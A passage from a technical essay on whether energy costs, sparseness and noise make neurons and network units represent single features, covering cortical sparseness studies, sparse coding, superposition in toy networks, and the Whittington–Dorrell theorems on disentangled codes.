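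Human cortex fits less well. Lennie's figures give an r of about 110 and a most efficient rate of 1.6 Hz, ten times the 0.16 Hz that he thought the energy supply could support. At 0.16 Hz, a neuron would carry only about half as many bits per unit of energy as it would at 1.6 Hz. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest one way to understand such a gap. An animal exploring at leisure does best with the most bits per unit of energy, but a cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information quickly, so its best code carries as much information as its available power allows, whatever the efficiency. Levy and Baxter's equation applies only to the leisurely case. A cortex with a great many neurons and a fixed fuel supply might have to fire below the most efficient rate. Fewer neurons firing more often would then carry more bits per unit of energy. If Lennie is right, something other than energy efficiency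 must explain why human cortex has so many neurons.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks*, reach a very different conclusion with mathematically the same model. They calculate that the most energy-efficient network has 30 to 40% of its neurons active. They define an active neuron as one that fires at 3 or 4 Hz for a second, and they add the resting energy use of ten glial cells to that of each neuron. An active neuron then uses only 2.3 to 3.1 times as much energy as a silent one.

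Neither choice seems right. The resting cost in the rodent budget corresponds to one glial cell per neuron, and using it at 4 Hz would raise the cost ratio from 3.1 to 7.4 and lower the best share of active neurons to about 20%. The firing rate of 3 to 4 Hz is also an average, but if a third of the neurons fired at that rate and the rest were silent, the average would be little more than 1 Hz. The paper is still a useful warning that the model predicts sparse firing only when an active neuron uses far more energy than a silent one.

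The 1996 derivation also leaves out noise, as *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* points out, and noise can favour sparse firing for separate reasons.

### How sparse cortex is

For a long time, most of the evidence came from electrodes that recorded one neuron at a time. Researchers measured lifetime sparseness and inferred population sparseness from it. These recordings are also biased towards busy neurons, as Lennie suspected.

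Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, measured population sparseness directly in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two awake macaques. They used a microscope and a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, as it does when the cell fires, to record nearly every neuron in a small patch. They recorded 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 982 in the other while each monkey viewed 2,250 natural images for one second apiece. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's highest response to any image. On average, an image strongly activated 6.0 neurons (0.49%) in the first monkey and 4.1 (0.42%) in the second.

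On average, a neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. With Tang and colleagues' definition, these averages have to match the average share of neurons that responded strongly to each image, so the match does not support their view that the two kinds of sparseness go together. Both averages are calculated from the same pairs of neuron and image that pass the threshold. In the first monkey, 6.0 neurons for each of 2,250 images and 11 images for each of 1,225 neurons both come to about 13,500 pairs. The recordings do show that the strong responses were spread across neurons, since most neurons responded strongly to at least one image.

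The headline figure depends heavily on the threshold, because a neuron that responds at 40% of its maximum counts as inactive. To see what the weaker responses contribute, Tang and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that uses the neurons' responses to identify which of the 2,250 images the monkey saw. With all the responses, it was right 54% of the time in the first monkey, against 0.04% by chance. With all but the strongest 0.5% of responses set to zero, it was still right 28% of the time, but it needed the top 40% to come within 1% of its full accuracy.

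Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, dispute the usual interpretation of such measurements. A population can look sparse for every picture because the same few neurons always fire the most. They therefore calculated the average correlation between the population's responses to different pictures, which they called pseudosparseness. It is 0 if each picture activates a new random set of neurons and 1 if all pictures produce the same pattern. In 12 sets of recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98.

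This matters for the energy argument because in Levy and Baxter's optimum every neuron fires equally often and independently of the others. If the same neurons fire most for every picture, the spikes use the same energy but carry less information. Lehky and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to differences in baseline firing, the rate at which a neuron fires regardless of the picture. In their model, giving all neurons the same baseline lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.33.

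Their evidence also has weaknesses. The V1 and V2 recordings came from anaesthetised animals, the populations had between 10 and 122 members, and some experiments used only eight stimuli. Their model predicts that a narrow set of stimuli raises the correlation, and the highest value, 0.98, came from an experiment with eight shapes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues compared each neuron with its own maximum, so a neuron that responded about equally to everything would have passed the threshold on every image. Almost none did, so the 0.5% figure does not come from a handful of permanently excited neurons. However, the imaging measured changes from each neuron's baseline brightness, so it provides little information about how often neurons fire at rest. Strong visual responses in the upper layers of V1 are probably very sparse, while total spiking, which determines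 how much energy the brain uses on firing, is probably less sparse.

Other measurements lie between these positions. Tang and colleagues cite recordings from auditory cortex in awake rodents in which fewer than 2% of neurons fired above 20 Hz in response to natural sounds. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, mention both sparse and dense results from visual cortex and say there is no settled threshold for calling activity sparse.

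### Sparse neurons with several meanings

Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of inputs, and half of those inputs show faces and half show bridges. The neuron is both sparse and polysemantic. Its low firing rate limits how often its features can occur in total, but not how many features it can respond to. If each feature occurs in one input in 10,000, a neuron can respond to a hundred of them and still fire on only 1% of inputs.

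Conversely, a neuron can have one meaning and still fire densely. A neuron that fires whenever it is daylight is active about half the time because daylight is common. If a feature is present 90% of the time, a neuron could save eight-ninths of its spikes by signalling the feature's absence instead, and it would be monosemantic either way.

A code can be sparse across both neurons and inputs and still use combinations of neurons to represent things. Suppose each object activates 5 neurons out of 100, and every set of five stands for a different object. There are about 75 million such sets, and each neuron belongs to 3.8 million of them. If all the objects are equally common, each neuron fires on 5% of inputs. Learning that a particular neuron is active gives 4.3 of the 26.2 bits needed to identify the object. That leaves 3.8 million possible objects, which need not share any recognisable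 feature.

Levy and Baxter's result gives no reason to prefer any of these arrangements over the others. For example, neuron 1 might fire for faces, neuron 2 for bridges and neuron 3 for daylight. Faces appear in 0.5% of pictures and bridges in another 0.5%, never together, and half the pictures of each kind are in daylight. Neurons 1 and 2 could instead be wired so that neuron 1 fires for faces by day and bridges by night, and neuron 2 fires for faces by night and bridges by day. Every combination of the three neurons would have the same probability as before, so each neuron would fire just as often, and the two codes would use the same energy and carry the same number of bits. No information would be lost, because neuron 3 shows whether it is day or night, and the three together determine whether the picture shows a face or a bridge.

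The same holds for larger populations. In Yang and colleagues' derivation, a pattern's probability at the optimum depends only on how many neurons are active in it. Any two patterns with equal numbers of spikes can therefore swap the inputs they stand for without changing the energy or the information. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open how a brain should assign inputs to patterns, and remark that most standard methods for doing so are not biologically plausible.

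Rewiring does make the code harder to use. In the original code, a downstream neuron can detect faces from neuron 1 alone. In the rewired code, it needs neuron 1 by day and neuron 2 by night, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the three neurons' activities can separate faces from the other cases. Any advantage the original code has for brains must come from how other neurons read it, or from limits on how neurons can combine variables, such as those in the theorem on single variables in the next section.

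### What charging for activity did to image patches

The best-known case in which a charge for activity did give units recognisable meanings is the sparse coding model that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. Their model represents a small patch of a photograph as a sum of learned patterns, each multiplied by the activity of one unit. It tries to minimise

cost = Σ over pixels (image − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

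φᵢ is the pattern belonging to unit i, and aᵢ is the unit's activity. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the image. In the second, S is a function that grows with the size of the activity, such as its absolute value, and λ sets how heavily activity is penalized relative to error. For each image, the model finds the activities that minimize the total of the two parts. It then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats this over many images.

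The patterns begin as random noise. After training on natural scenes, they become short edges, each at a particular position and angle. Simple cells in macaque V1 respond to the same kinds of patterns, as Zylberberg and DeWeese explain. The match impressed neuroscientists because nothing about V1 went into the model beyond its general form.

An image that contains one edge shows why this happens. If one unit's pattern is that edge, the model needs only a single activity of 1. If two units each carry a mixture of that edge and another, both must be active, and the absolute-value penalty is larger, as with the rotated pair of features earlier. The penalty therefore aligns units with the parts that make up images. This works because the model has to rebuild each image as a plain sum, with one fixed pattern per unit. That requirement would rule out the neuron that switched between faces and bridges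 at nightfall, but Levy and Baxter's calculation doesn't include it.

The learned patterns also depend on the images. Edges are rare in any one place, so most patches need only a few of them. If the images were instead sums of parts whose strengths all followed the same bell curve, the penalty on activity would not favor any one set of patterns, since any rotation of the units would have the same average penalty.

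The model also needs a rule that limits the size of its patterns, because doubling every pattern and halving every activity would lower the activity penalty without changing the image. Olshausen and Field's program therefore adjusts the size of the patterns to keep activities near a set level. This explicit adjustment rules out the scaling symmetry that Whittington and Dorrell describe.

It is unclear whether any of this shows that brains save energy. The second part of the model's objective can be read as a penalty on spikes, or equally as an assumption that the causes of images are rare, which would help a brain interpret images even if spikes used no energy. Both readings lead to the same patterns, so the model's success does not favour either one.

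The theory is also consistent with a result that seemed to contradict it. If a network learns a better description of natural images as it develops, one would expect its activity to become sparser. Pietro Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in young ferrets watching films of natural scenes and found that activity became less sparse as the animals matured. Zylberberg and DeWeese reproduced this decline in a network of 250 spiking model neurons. Sparseness fell during learning when the neurons began with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition between them, and rose when they began with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both networks ended at similar levels of sparseness and learned receptive fields that matched those of macaque neurons. In Olshausen and Field's own program, sparseness could also rise or fall, depending on the size of the initial patterns.

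This defence of sparse coding is convincing, but if sparse coding is compatible with both trends, then measuring sparseness during development does little to test it. Even in a perfect sparse coding model of V1, neurons are monosemantic only at the level of edges, so the same neuron fires for a face or a bridge if either has the right edge in the right place.

### Why rarer features share units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks, which they called toy models, and found that units tended to represent several features each when the features were sparse, meaning that each feature seldom appeared in the input. Olshausen and Field's result can give the opposite impression, that sparseness in the world leads to units with one meaning each. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparseness of the features and did not penalize activity.

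Their networks had to compress a list of features into fewer hidden numbers and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the output to remove small errors. One network had five features of differing importance and two hidden numbers. When all the features were present all the time, it gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and then all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

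The tradeoff is easy to calculate with two features, A and B, and one hidden number. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The network can represent A perfectly and always guess the average for B, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Or it can store A as +1 and B as −1 in the same number and read them back with separate ReLUs. This works unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the network misses both. The squared error is then 2, so the average is 2p².

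| How often each feature is present (p) | Error if B is left out | Error if A and B share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Sharing is better whenever p, the probability that a feature is active, is below a third, and at p = 0.01 it reduces the error about fiftyfold. The error from leaving a feature out is proportional to p, but the error from sharing is proportional to p², because features only interfere when both are active. So the rarer the features are, the more of them a network represents with the same units. By the same arithmetic, a neuron can respond to a hundred rare features while firing on 1% of inputs.

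Olshausen and Field's model also worked with rare features, yet each of its units came to represent one pattern, so rarity alone does not determine whether units have a single meaning. Their model penalised activity and had enough units for the patterns it had to learn, while the toy networks had no penalty on activity but too few units. Visual cortex may not have the same shortage of units. Tang and colleagues note that V1 has at least 200 times as many neurons as thalamic inputs, and they cite theorists who expect its neurons to be highly specialised for that reason. But this ratio compares neurons with inputs, not features, and nobody knows how many features V1 would need to represent.

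Researchers have since kept the central idea of the toy models but no longer blame superposition for every polysemantic unit. Klindt and colleagues still assume that networks represent features as directions that add up. In one test, they showed a vision network a picture of an elephant with a pink ball and compared its response with the sum of its responses to separate pictures of each. The two matched far better than the similarity between the separate responses would predict, whereas adding the pixels of the pictures gave no such match. They tested ten further examples, which illustrate the idea but are too few to show much about how widely it holds.

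Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing signals from few measurements, shows that N features can be recovered from far fewer than N units if only a few features are present at a time. If K features are present, the number of units required grows roughly as K log(N/K). For a million possible features with 50 present at once, this is about 500, multiplied by a constant that depends on the method. Recovering the features means finding the smallest set that explains the units' activity, usually by sparse coding, the method that Olshausen and Field had applied to photographs.

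Sparse coding, applied to the internals of language models, produces elements that people find easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues describe experiments on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. In one, people had to spot the odd word out in a group whose other words all scored highly on the same number. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original numbers and 71% after sparse coding. In another, the score was 46% with a standard compression method and 92% with a sparse code restricted to nonnegative values. Researchers compute these sparse codes afterwards, with as many elements as they choose, and the network's own units remain as mixed as before.

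## When an energy limit gives each neuron a single variable

Levy and Baxter's calculation gave no reason to prefer neurons that each represent one variable, because it let a code assign inputs to spike patterns in any way. Whittington and colleagues consider only codes in which each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of factors plus a constant. A factor is a property whose true value the experimenter knows, such as an animal's position. They prove that the codes of this kind that use the least energy are disentangled, meaning that each neuron represents at most one factor.

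### The theorem

Suppose there are k independent factors, e₁ to e_k. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of σ², and ranges from −a to a. The rate of neuron j is

z_j = M_j1 e₁ + … + M_jk e_k + b_j

where the M's are weights and b_j is the neuron's baseline. No rate may fall below zero, and the variances of all the neurons' rates must add up to a fixed amount, C. Without that last condition, the cheapest code would be silence. The cost is the average sum of squared rates (L2).

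A neuron's average squared rate equals the variance of its rate plus the square of its mean rate. Since the factors average 0, the mean rate is the neuron's baseline. The total energy use is therefore C plus the sum of the squared baselines, and only the baselines can make it differ between codes.

A baseline has to be large enough to keep the rate at or above zero in the worst case. The factors are independent, so at some point they all take their worst values together, and the baseline has to be a(|M_j1| + … + |M_jk|). Squaring these baselines and adding C gives

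cost = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ_j Σ_{l≠m} |M_jl||M_jm|

The first term is the same for every code. The second multiplies together each neuron's weights for different factors, so it is zero only if no neuron has a nonzero weight for more than one factor.

For example, suppose two factors are uniform on [−1, 1], so each has a variance of 1/3. One pair of neurons mixes them, with weights (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron's weighted sum is lowest, at −1.4, when the factors are −1 and 1, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. The second neuron also needs a baseline of 1.4.

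| Code | Baseline of each neuron | Total variance | Total of squared baselines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 0.67 | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| One factor each: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 |

If rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline and both would use 0.67 units of energy. Mixing therefore takes more energy because rates can't be negative, and the difference matters because energy use is penalized. Even the unmixed code uses three quarters of its energy on baselines, which carry no information.

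The theorem limits how many factors each neuron can carry, but several neurons can still carry the same factor. Four neurons that each carry a factor at half strength have the same L2 penalty as one neuron that carries it at full strength, since 4 × (½)² = 1.

A brain usually receives mixtures of factors, as when an image depends on both the position of an object and the light. Whittington and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. It requires that a linear readout of the neurons reproduce the mixed input exactly, and that the squared readout weights add up to a fixed amount. Without this limit on the weights, a code could keep saving energy by scaling its rates down and its readout weights up. The factors must also affect the input along perpendicular directions and with equal strength, which is approximately true if a few factors mix at random into many measurements. Under these conditions,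 the code that uses the least energy again gives each neuron one factor.

### What the networks learned

Whittington and colleagues also trained networks to see whether they would learn such codes. In the simplest test, a random rotation mixed six independent factors into six inputs, and a network with one hidden layer of 188 units had to output another linear mixture of the factors. The training loss included penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. With all three penalties, the hidden units divided into groups that each represented one factor. When they removed any one of the penalties, the units still mixed factors. An ordinary ReLU network trained with weight decay already has nonnegative activity and a penalty on squared weights, so it lacks only the penalty on squared activity.

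Networks with five hidden layers of ReLU units also learned one factor per unit in every layer. But when the inputs were cubed, only the later layers did so. The early layers had to undo the cubing, so their units could not be linear functions of the factors.

A harder test used a standard benchmark of images of three-dimensional shapes, in which six known factors vary. The network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short, noisy code (here ten numbers) and then rebuilds the image from it. This network's loss already discourages large activity, so Whittington and colleagues added only nonnegativity and a penalty on the weights that rebuild the image. They scored each network on whether a single unit carried much more information about a factor than any other unit did. The scores were competitive with those of published methods, and often better, although those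 methods explicitly train their units to be independent. Adding only a ReLU improved the scores of β-VAE, a well-known method of that kind.

These results are encouraging, but the tasks were favourable. In every case the researchers knew the factors, the factors varied independently, and the layer had more units than factors, up to thirty times as many.

### Neurons that rest at zero

Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof of the second theorem, and Whittington and colleagues include a correction in the version of the paper current in October 2026. The original proof assumed that what the readout recovers from the neurons fully determines their rates. But if there are more neurons than factors, many patterns of activity give the same readout, and which of them a code uses can depend nonlinearly on the factors.

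The correction gives an example with four neurons, in which the same two uniform factors are rotated by 45 degrees to get u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Two neurons encode u by firing at max(0, u) and max(0, −u), and the readout recovers u by subtracting the second rate from the first. The other two neurons encode v in the same way. All four neurons depend on both factors, so the code is mixed.

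At any moment, at least one neuron in each pair is silent, and the other's squared rate is u² or v², depending on the pair. The average metabolic cost is therefore the average of u² + v², which equals the average of e₁² + e₂², or 2/3. The best linear code with the same limit on readout weights has an average cost of 4/3. That is half of the 2.67 in the table because the squared readout weights add up to 4 here and to 2 there, and stronger readout weights allow lower rates. The correction also proves that no nonnegative code can have an average cost below 2/3 with this limit.

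The saving does not depend on the rotation, which matters more than its size. If the pairs split e₁ and e₂ instead of u and v, each neuron encodes a single variable and the energy use is still 2/3. It is the same at every angle in between. The baseline was the only reason to avoid mixing, and neurons in split pairs don't need one because they rest at zero.

The second theorem now states explicitly, as the first always did, that rates must be linear in the factors, and both theorems hold under that assumption. Whittington and colleagues write that their evidence for nonlinear codes is empirical. Real neurons and ReLU units both have thresholds, and ReLU units compute exactly the kind of function that the example uses. For both, therefore, the case that an energy limit gives each unit a single variable rests more on simulations than on proof.

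Split codes are also common in biology. The retina has ON cells, which respond to increases in light, and OFF cells, which respond to decreases. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, calculated when such a split saves energy for a single variable I that is never negative. They used an L2 cost on rates and readout weights. One kind of neuron is enough if

probability that I = 0 > (mean of I)² / (mean of I²)

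and otherwise the best code uses both ON and OFF neurons. Suppose the variable is present with probability p and, when present, is uniform between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then 3p/4, so a single kind of neuron is best if the variable is present less than 57% of the time. Dorrell and his co-authors use this to explain why dense retinal codes split variables in two and sparse cortical codes do not.

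The same paper partly defends studying single neurons. To measure how similar the population's responses to two inputs are, one can multiply them neuron by neuron and add up the products. Doing this for every pair of inputs gives a table of similarities. Rotating the code leaves this table unchanged, so one usually cannot tell from the table alone what any neuron responds to. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if the neurons' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation other than a reordering of the neurons would make some firing rate negative, so every nonnegative code with that table contains the same neurons.

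This determines the neurons only once the table of response similarities is fixed. In the correction's example, the tidy and mixed split codes use the same energy but have different tables. The responses to the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 in the tidy code and 0.5 in the mixed one. Even when the table determines the neurons, they may be mixed.

### Counting spikes instead of squares

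Whittington and Dorrell note that L2 is the only energy penalty unchanged by any rotation of the neural activity, so L1, which more closely matches the energy used by spikes, should favour some rotations over others. But L1 does not always favour those in which each neuron encodes a single variable.

Whittington and colleagues had already tried L1 penalties of various strengths on activity with their six uniform factors, as well as L1 penalties on the weights, and none produced one factor per unit. They explain this geometrically. For two neurons whose activity can have either sign, the patterns with the same L1 penalty form a diamond with its points on the axes. Two independent uniform factors fill a square, which fits inside the smallest diamond when it is turned by 45 degrees, and that rotation mixes the factors as much as possible.

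The split codes in the correction can be compared in the same way, though neither paper does so. The rates of the two neurons in a pair add up to |u|, so the L1 cost of the whole code is the average of |u| + |v|.

- For uniform factors, |e| averages 0.5, so the tidy code costs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For the 45-degree mixture, |e₁ + e₂| averages 2/3, which becomes 0.471 after dividing by √2. The other pair costs the same, so the total is 0.943. The mixture is about 6% cheaper, and no other angle does better.
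- Now suppose that each factor is zero 90% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. The tidy code costs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.20. In the mixture, the activity adds up to √2 whenever at least one factor is present, which happens 19% of the time. The cost is 0.19 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27, a third more than the tidy code.

If each factor is present with probability p, a code with one factor per neuron uses energy 2p, and a code that mixes factors in each neuron uses √2 × p(2 − p). The mixed code uses less energy only when p is above about 0.59.

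The reason is related to the bell curves in Olshausen and Field's model. Adding independent factors produces a distribution closer to a bell curve, whose average absolute value is about 0.80 standard deviations. That average is 0.87 for a uniform factor, so mixing lowers energy use, but 0.32 for the rare factor, so mixing raises it.

So a cost per spike can make each neuron represent a single feature even without a baseline, if the features are rare. Many features that people would name, such as a particular face, are rare. Others, such as an animal's position or running speed, always have some value, and for those a cost per spike on split neurons favours mixing features within a neuron.

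### Categories

Whittington and colleagues also proved a theorem for the case where exactly one of several equally likely categories is present at a time. If there are enough neurons, firing rates are nonnegative and the readout weights have a fixed total size, the code with the lowest L2 cost gives each neuron at most one category.

The proof relies on the fact that nonnegative numbers add up to zero only if each of them is zero. For a given amount of activity, the readout weights are smallest when the population responses to different categories are at right angles. Two responses are at right angles if the products of each neuron's rates for the two categories add up to zero. Firing rates can't be negative, so every product must be zero, which means that no neuron can respond to both categories.

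Suppose category A drives two neurons at rates 1 and 0, and category B drives them at 0.6 and 0.8. The sum of squared rates is 1 for each category, the same as if each had a private neuron. But the two responses overlap, so the readout needs larger weights to tell them apart, with squared weights that add up to 3.1, compared with 2 for private neurons. The preference for private neurons therefore comes from the readout. Under an L2 cost, a neuron that responds to two categories uses no more energy than two neurons that respond to one each, because the categories never occur together.

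The correction does not affect this theorem. Categories have no intermediate values, so any rule that assigns each category a population response is automatically linear in the categories, and no split code can be a counterexample.

Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder on six categories, and each unit came to respond to one category whether they used their usual three constraints or an L1 penalty. They suggest the theorem could explain cells that respond to one specific concept, but acknowledge that a pressure towards sparseness would explain them equally well.

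### The range of the factors matters, not their independence

Whittington and colleagues assumed that the factors are independent, which is seldom true in the world. Their proof uses independence mainly to establish that all the factors sometimes take their worst values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly what the theorem needs instead, still for linear, nonnegative codes with L2 costs on rates and weights.

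Two factors can each range from −1 to 1 while their absolute values never add up to more than 1. If all combinations within that limit are equally common, the factors form a diamond on a plot of one against the other. A neuron that weights both factors by 0.71 has its lowest point at −0.71, so it needs a baseline of only 0.71. A pair of such neurons, mixing the factors at 45 degrees, has an energy use of 1.33, compared with 2.33 for a pair with one factor each. The mixed code therefore uses less energy even though the factors are uncorrelated.

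Separate neurons can still be best if only the outermost corners of the square of possible values are missing. If the absolute values of the two variables can add up to at most t, then t = 2 allows every combination, and separate neurons use the least energy as long as t is greater than √2, or about 1.41. At t = √2, about 17% of the square is missing.

Dorrell and colleagues give a general condition based on an ellipse, which is determined by the smallest value of each factor and the correlations between factors. The code that uses the least energy gives each neuron one factor if and only if the ellipse fits inside a rubber band stretched around all the data points. For uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which explains the threshold of √2. Correlation flattens the circle, but it still fits inside the square of possible values. So if all four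 corners of the square occur in the data, one factor per neuron is optimal however strongly the factors are correlated.

The rule extends to factors with several dimensions, such as position on a circle, and to costs that grow as any power of the rate greater than 1, though in those cases the paper proves only that freely combining ranges are sufficient. With an L1 cost, the proof guarantees only that one factor per neuron is no worse than mixing factors. For instance, a neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has an average rate of 1.4, the same as the total for two neurons with weights 0.8 and 0.6 that carry one factor each. In the example from the start of this section, the L1 cost is still lower when each neuron carries one factor, at 2 against 2.8, but only because each factor then has all its activity in one neuron instead of spread over two.

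Dorrell and colleagues tested the rule on many small datasets. The rule predicted which networks would mix their factors, but a measure of the factors' statistical dependence did not. In one case, removing a single data point at a corner changed the best code from separate to mixed.

The pattern also held, less exactly, in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network received an image with one bright pixel and was trained to output which region the pixel was in and where it was within that region. Separate units encoded the two answers when all combinations occurred. Units became mixed when Dorrell and colleagues removed the corner combinations from the training data, but not when they removed the diagonal. Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, behaved similarly. A network trained to produce two waves used separate units for each when their frequencies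 had no simple relationship, but mixed units when one frequency was an exact multiple of the other. If one wave is twice as fast as the other, it reaches its lowest point only when the slower wave is at zero, so two corners of the square of possible combinations never occur.

The theory also fits a difference between two experiments on grid cells, which fire when a rat is at regularly spaced locations. Rewards distorted these cells' firing patterns only in the experiment where some combinations of position and reward could not occur.

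Because extreme values matter so much, even rare events can affect whether a network keeps variables separate. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on four points at the corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network represented all four points and kept the two variables separate. With a lighter penalty, it ignored the rare point and mixed the variables. Brains presumably tolerate some error, so a combination that almost never occurs may not be enough to keep two variables separate.

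Correlated factors can also mislead researchers about what a neuron represents. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to keep track of three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. As the theory predicts, each unit followed one object. An observer who knew of only two of the objects would find that units following the third responded to both known objects, and would wrongly conclude that these units encoded a mixture of the two.

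### When the inputs already overlap

The range rule assumes that the factors reach the neurons along directions at right angles. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues extend it to overlapping directions. If two factors arrive along similar directions, a code can use smaller weights by also representing them along similar directions, which means sharing neurons. The size of the ellipse depends on the overlap and on λ, the importance of the weight penalty relative to the activity cost. In the earlier rule, λ made no difference.

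For two independent factors that are uniform on [−1, 1], with input directions of length 1, the new condition simplifies considerably. If c is the cosine of the angle between the directions (0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) and is not negative, separate neurons are best when

c × (4/3 + 2λ/(1 − c²)) < 1

| Importance of the weight penalty (λ) | Largest overlap (c) at which separate neurons are best |
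|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

Even independent factors can end up in the same neurons if their inputs overlap and strong connections use a lot of energy. A linear code would normally mix two factors that rarely take their lowest values together, but with some input overlaps, separate neurons use less energy.

This matters for brains because synapses use more energy than spikes, according to the revised budget. If stronger synapses use more energy, λ is not small. Neither λ nor the overlaps are known for real neural tissue, so the condition shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

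### What the energy premise needs

A penalty on activity makes each neuron represent a single variable only when several other conditions also hold. Brains and ordinary trained networks meet those conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Brains | Ordinary trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rates cannot be negative | Yes | Yes, with ReLU units |
| Activity has a cost | Yes, roughly in proportion to spikes | No |
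| Connection strength has a cost | Probably, through synaptic currents | Often, through weight decay |
| The code is linear, or the features are rare | Varies between areas and variables | Varies between layers and features |
| Extreme values of the factors combine freely | Depends on the animal's surroundings | Depends on the training data |
| Input directions overlap little | Unknown | Varies |
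| There are enough neurons | Unknown | Probably not, in language models |

The whole argument depends on a difference between brains and networks that only the second row shows. Several other rows could easily matter more for any particular neuron.

The last condition is the hardest to avoid. An exact linear readout of 100 independent factors needs at least 100 neurons, because the firing rates of N neurons can vary in at most N independent ways. With fewer neurons than factors, no code meets the theorem's requirements, so the theorem does not apply. *Convex Efficient Coding* assumes even more neurons in its general results, more than the number of data points, though the range condition still holds with fewer if the best code needs only a few.

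Whittington and colleagues suggest that a brain needs neurons only for the concepts that other neurons read out, not for every possible concept. This eases the requirement but does not show that brains meet it.

In a network with too few units, penalizing activity may instead change which features the network represents. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units and three rare features that never occur together. Features A and B can each have their own unit, but C then has to activate both, at 0.71 each. An L2 penalty is no larger for C than for the others. Under an L1 penalty, C's activity adds up to 1.41 instead of 1, so a strong enough penalty might lead the network to stop representing C, which would leave both units monosemantic.

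## What neural noise favours

The fourth premise of the argument is that noise, like the need to save energy, favours neurons that each stand for one thing. Neurons are noisier than the units of a trained network, but whether their noise favours such a code depends on the kind of noise and on what the neurons have to represent.

### How much neurons vary

When an animal sees the same picture many times, the number of spikes from a neuron in its visual cortex varies from trial to trial. Neuroscientists measure this variation with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count across trials divided by its mean. The Fano factor is 1 for a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random moments with a fixed average rate. A Poisson neuron that averages 10 spikes per trial has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so counts of 7 or 13 are common. According to *Shared input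 and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, neurons in living animals typically have Fano factors close to 1 over a broad range of firing rates.

Synapses add more noise, because a spike releases transmitter at only about one terminal in four. If each release is a matter of chance, an average of 10 spikes produces an average of 2.5 releases at one terminal. Random failures turn a Poisson process into another Poisson process with a lower mean, so the standard deviation of the releases is 1.6. The mean is therefore only 1.6 times the standard deviation for the releases, compared with 3.2 times for the spikes. A receiving cell has to combine several terminals to make up for this loss.

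Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much of this variability is noise. In 1993, William Softky and Christof Koch pointed out that a neuron adding up hundreds of small inputs should fire fairly regularly, because random variations in the inputs average out, yet neurons in monkey cortex fired far more irregularly. They suggested that cortical neurons respond to inputs arriving almost simultaneously, in which case the precise timing of spikes could carry information. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome replied that irregular firing also follows if inhibition nearly cancels excitation, because the neuron's voltage then stays just below the firing threshold and small random fluctuations set off spikes. In their account, the timing of single spikes carries little information, and groups of 50 to 100 neurons represent quantities through their average firing rate.

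Irregular firing can also be repeatable. In *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency*, Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2013) simulated a small patch of neuron whose ion channels opened and closed at random, and gave it the same fluctuating input many times. Adding inhibition five times as strong as the excitation made the gaps between spikes more irregular, but this irregularity came mostly from the input. The spikes became more consistent from trial to trial, and the part of the response that differed between identical trials fell by a factor of 2.3 on average.

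Averaging over many neurons removes noise only if the neurons don't share it. Suppose each pair in a group of 100 neurons has a noise correlation of 0.1. Averaging the group reduces the variance to 11% of a single neuron's, compared with 1% if the noise were independent, and adding more neurons can't reduce it below 10%. To test how much this matters, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex for *High-precision coding in visual cortex* (2021). They could use the activity of the whole population to distinguish orientations about 0.35 degrees apart, almost 100 times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. So either the neurons share little noise, or the shared noise doesn't resemble the change in activity that a different orientation causes.

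This result suggests that cortex as a whole is much more precise than its individual neurons. Single neurons are still variable, though, and a code has to work with them.
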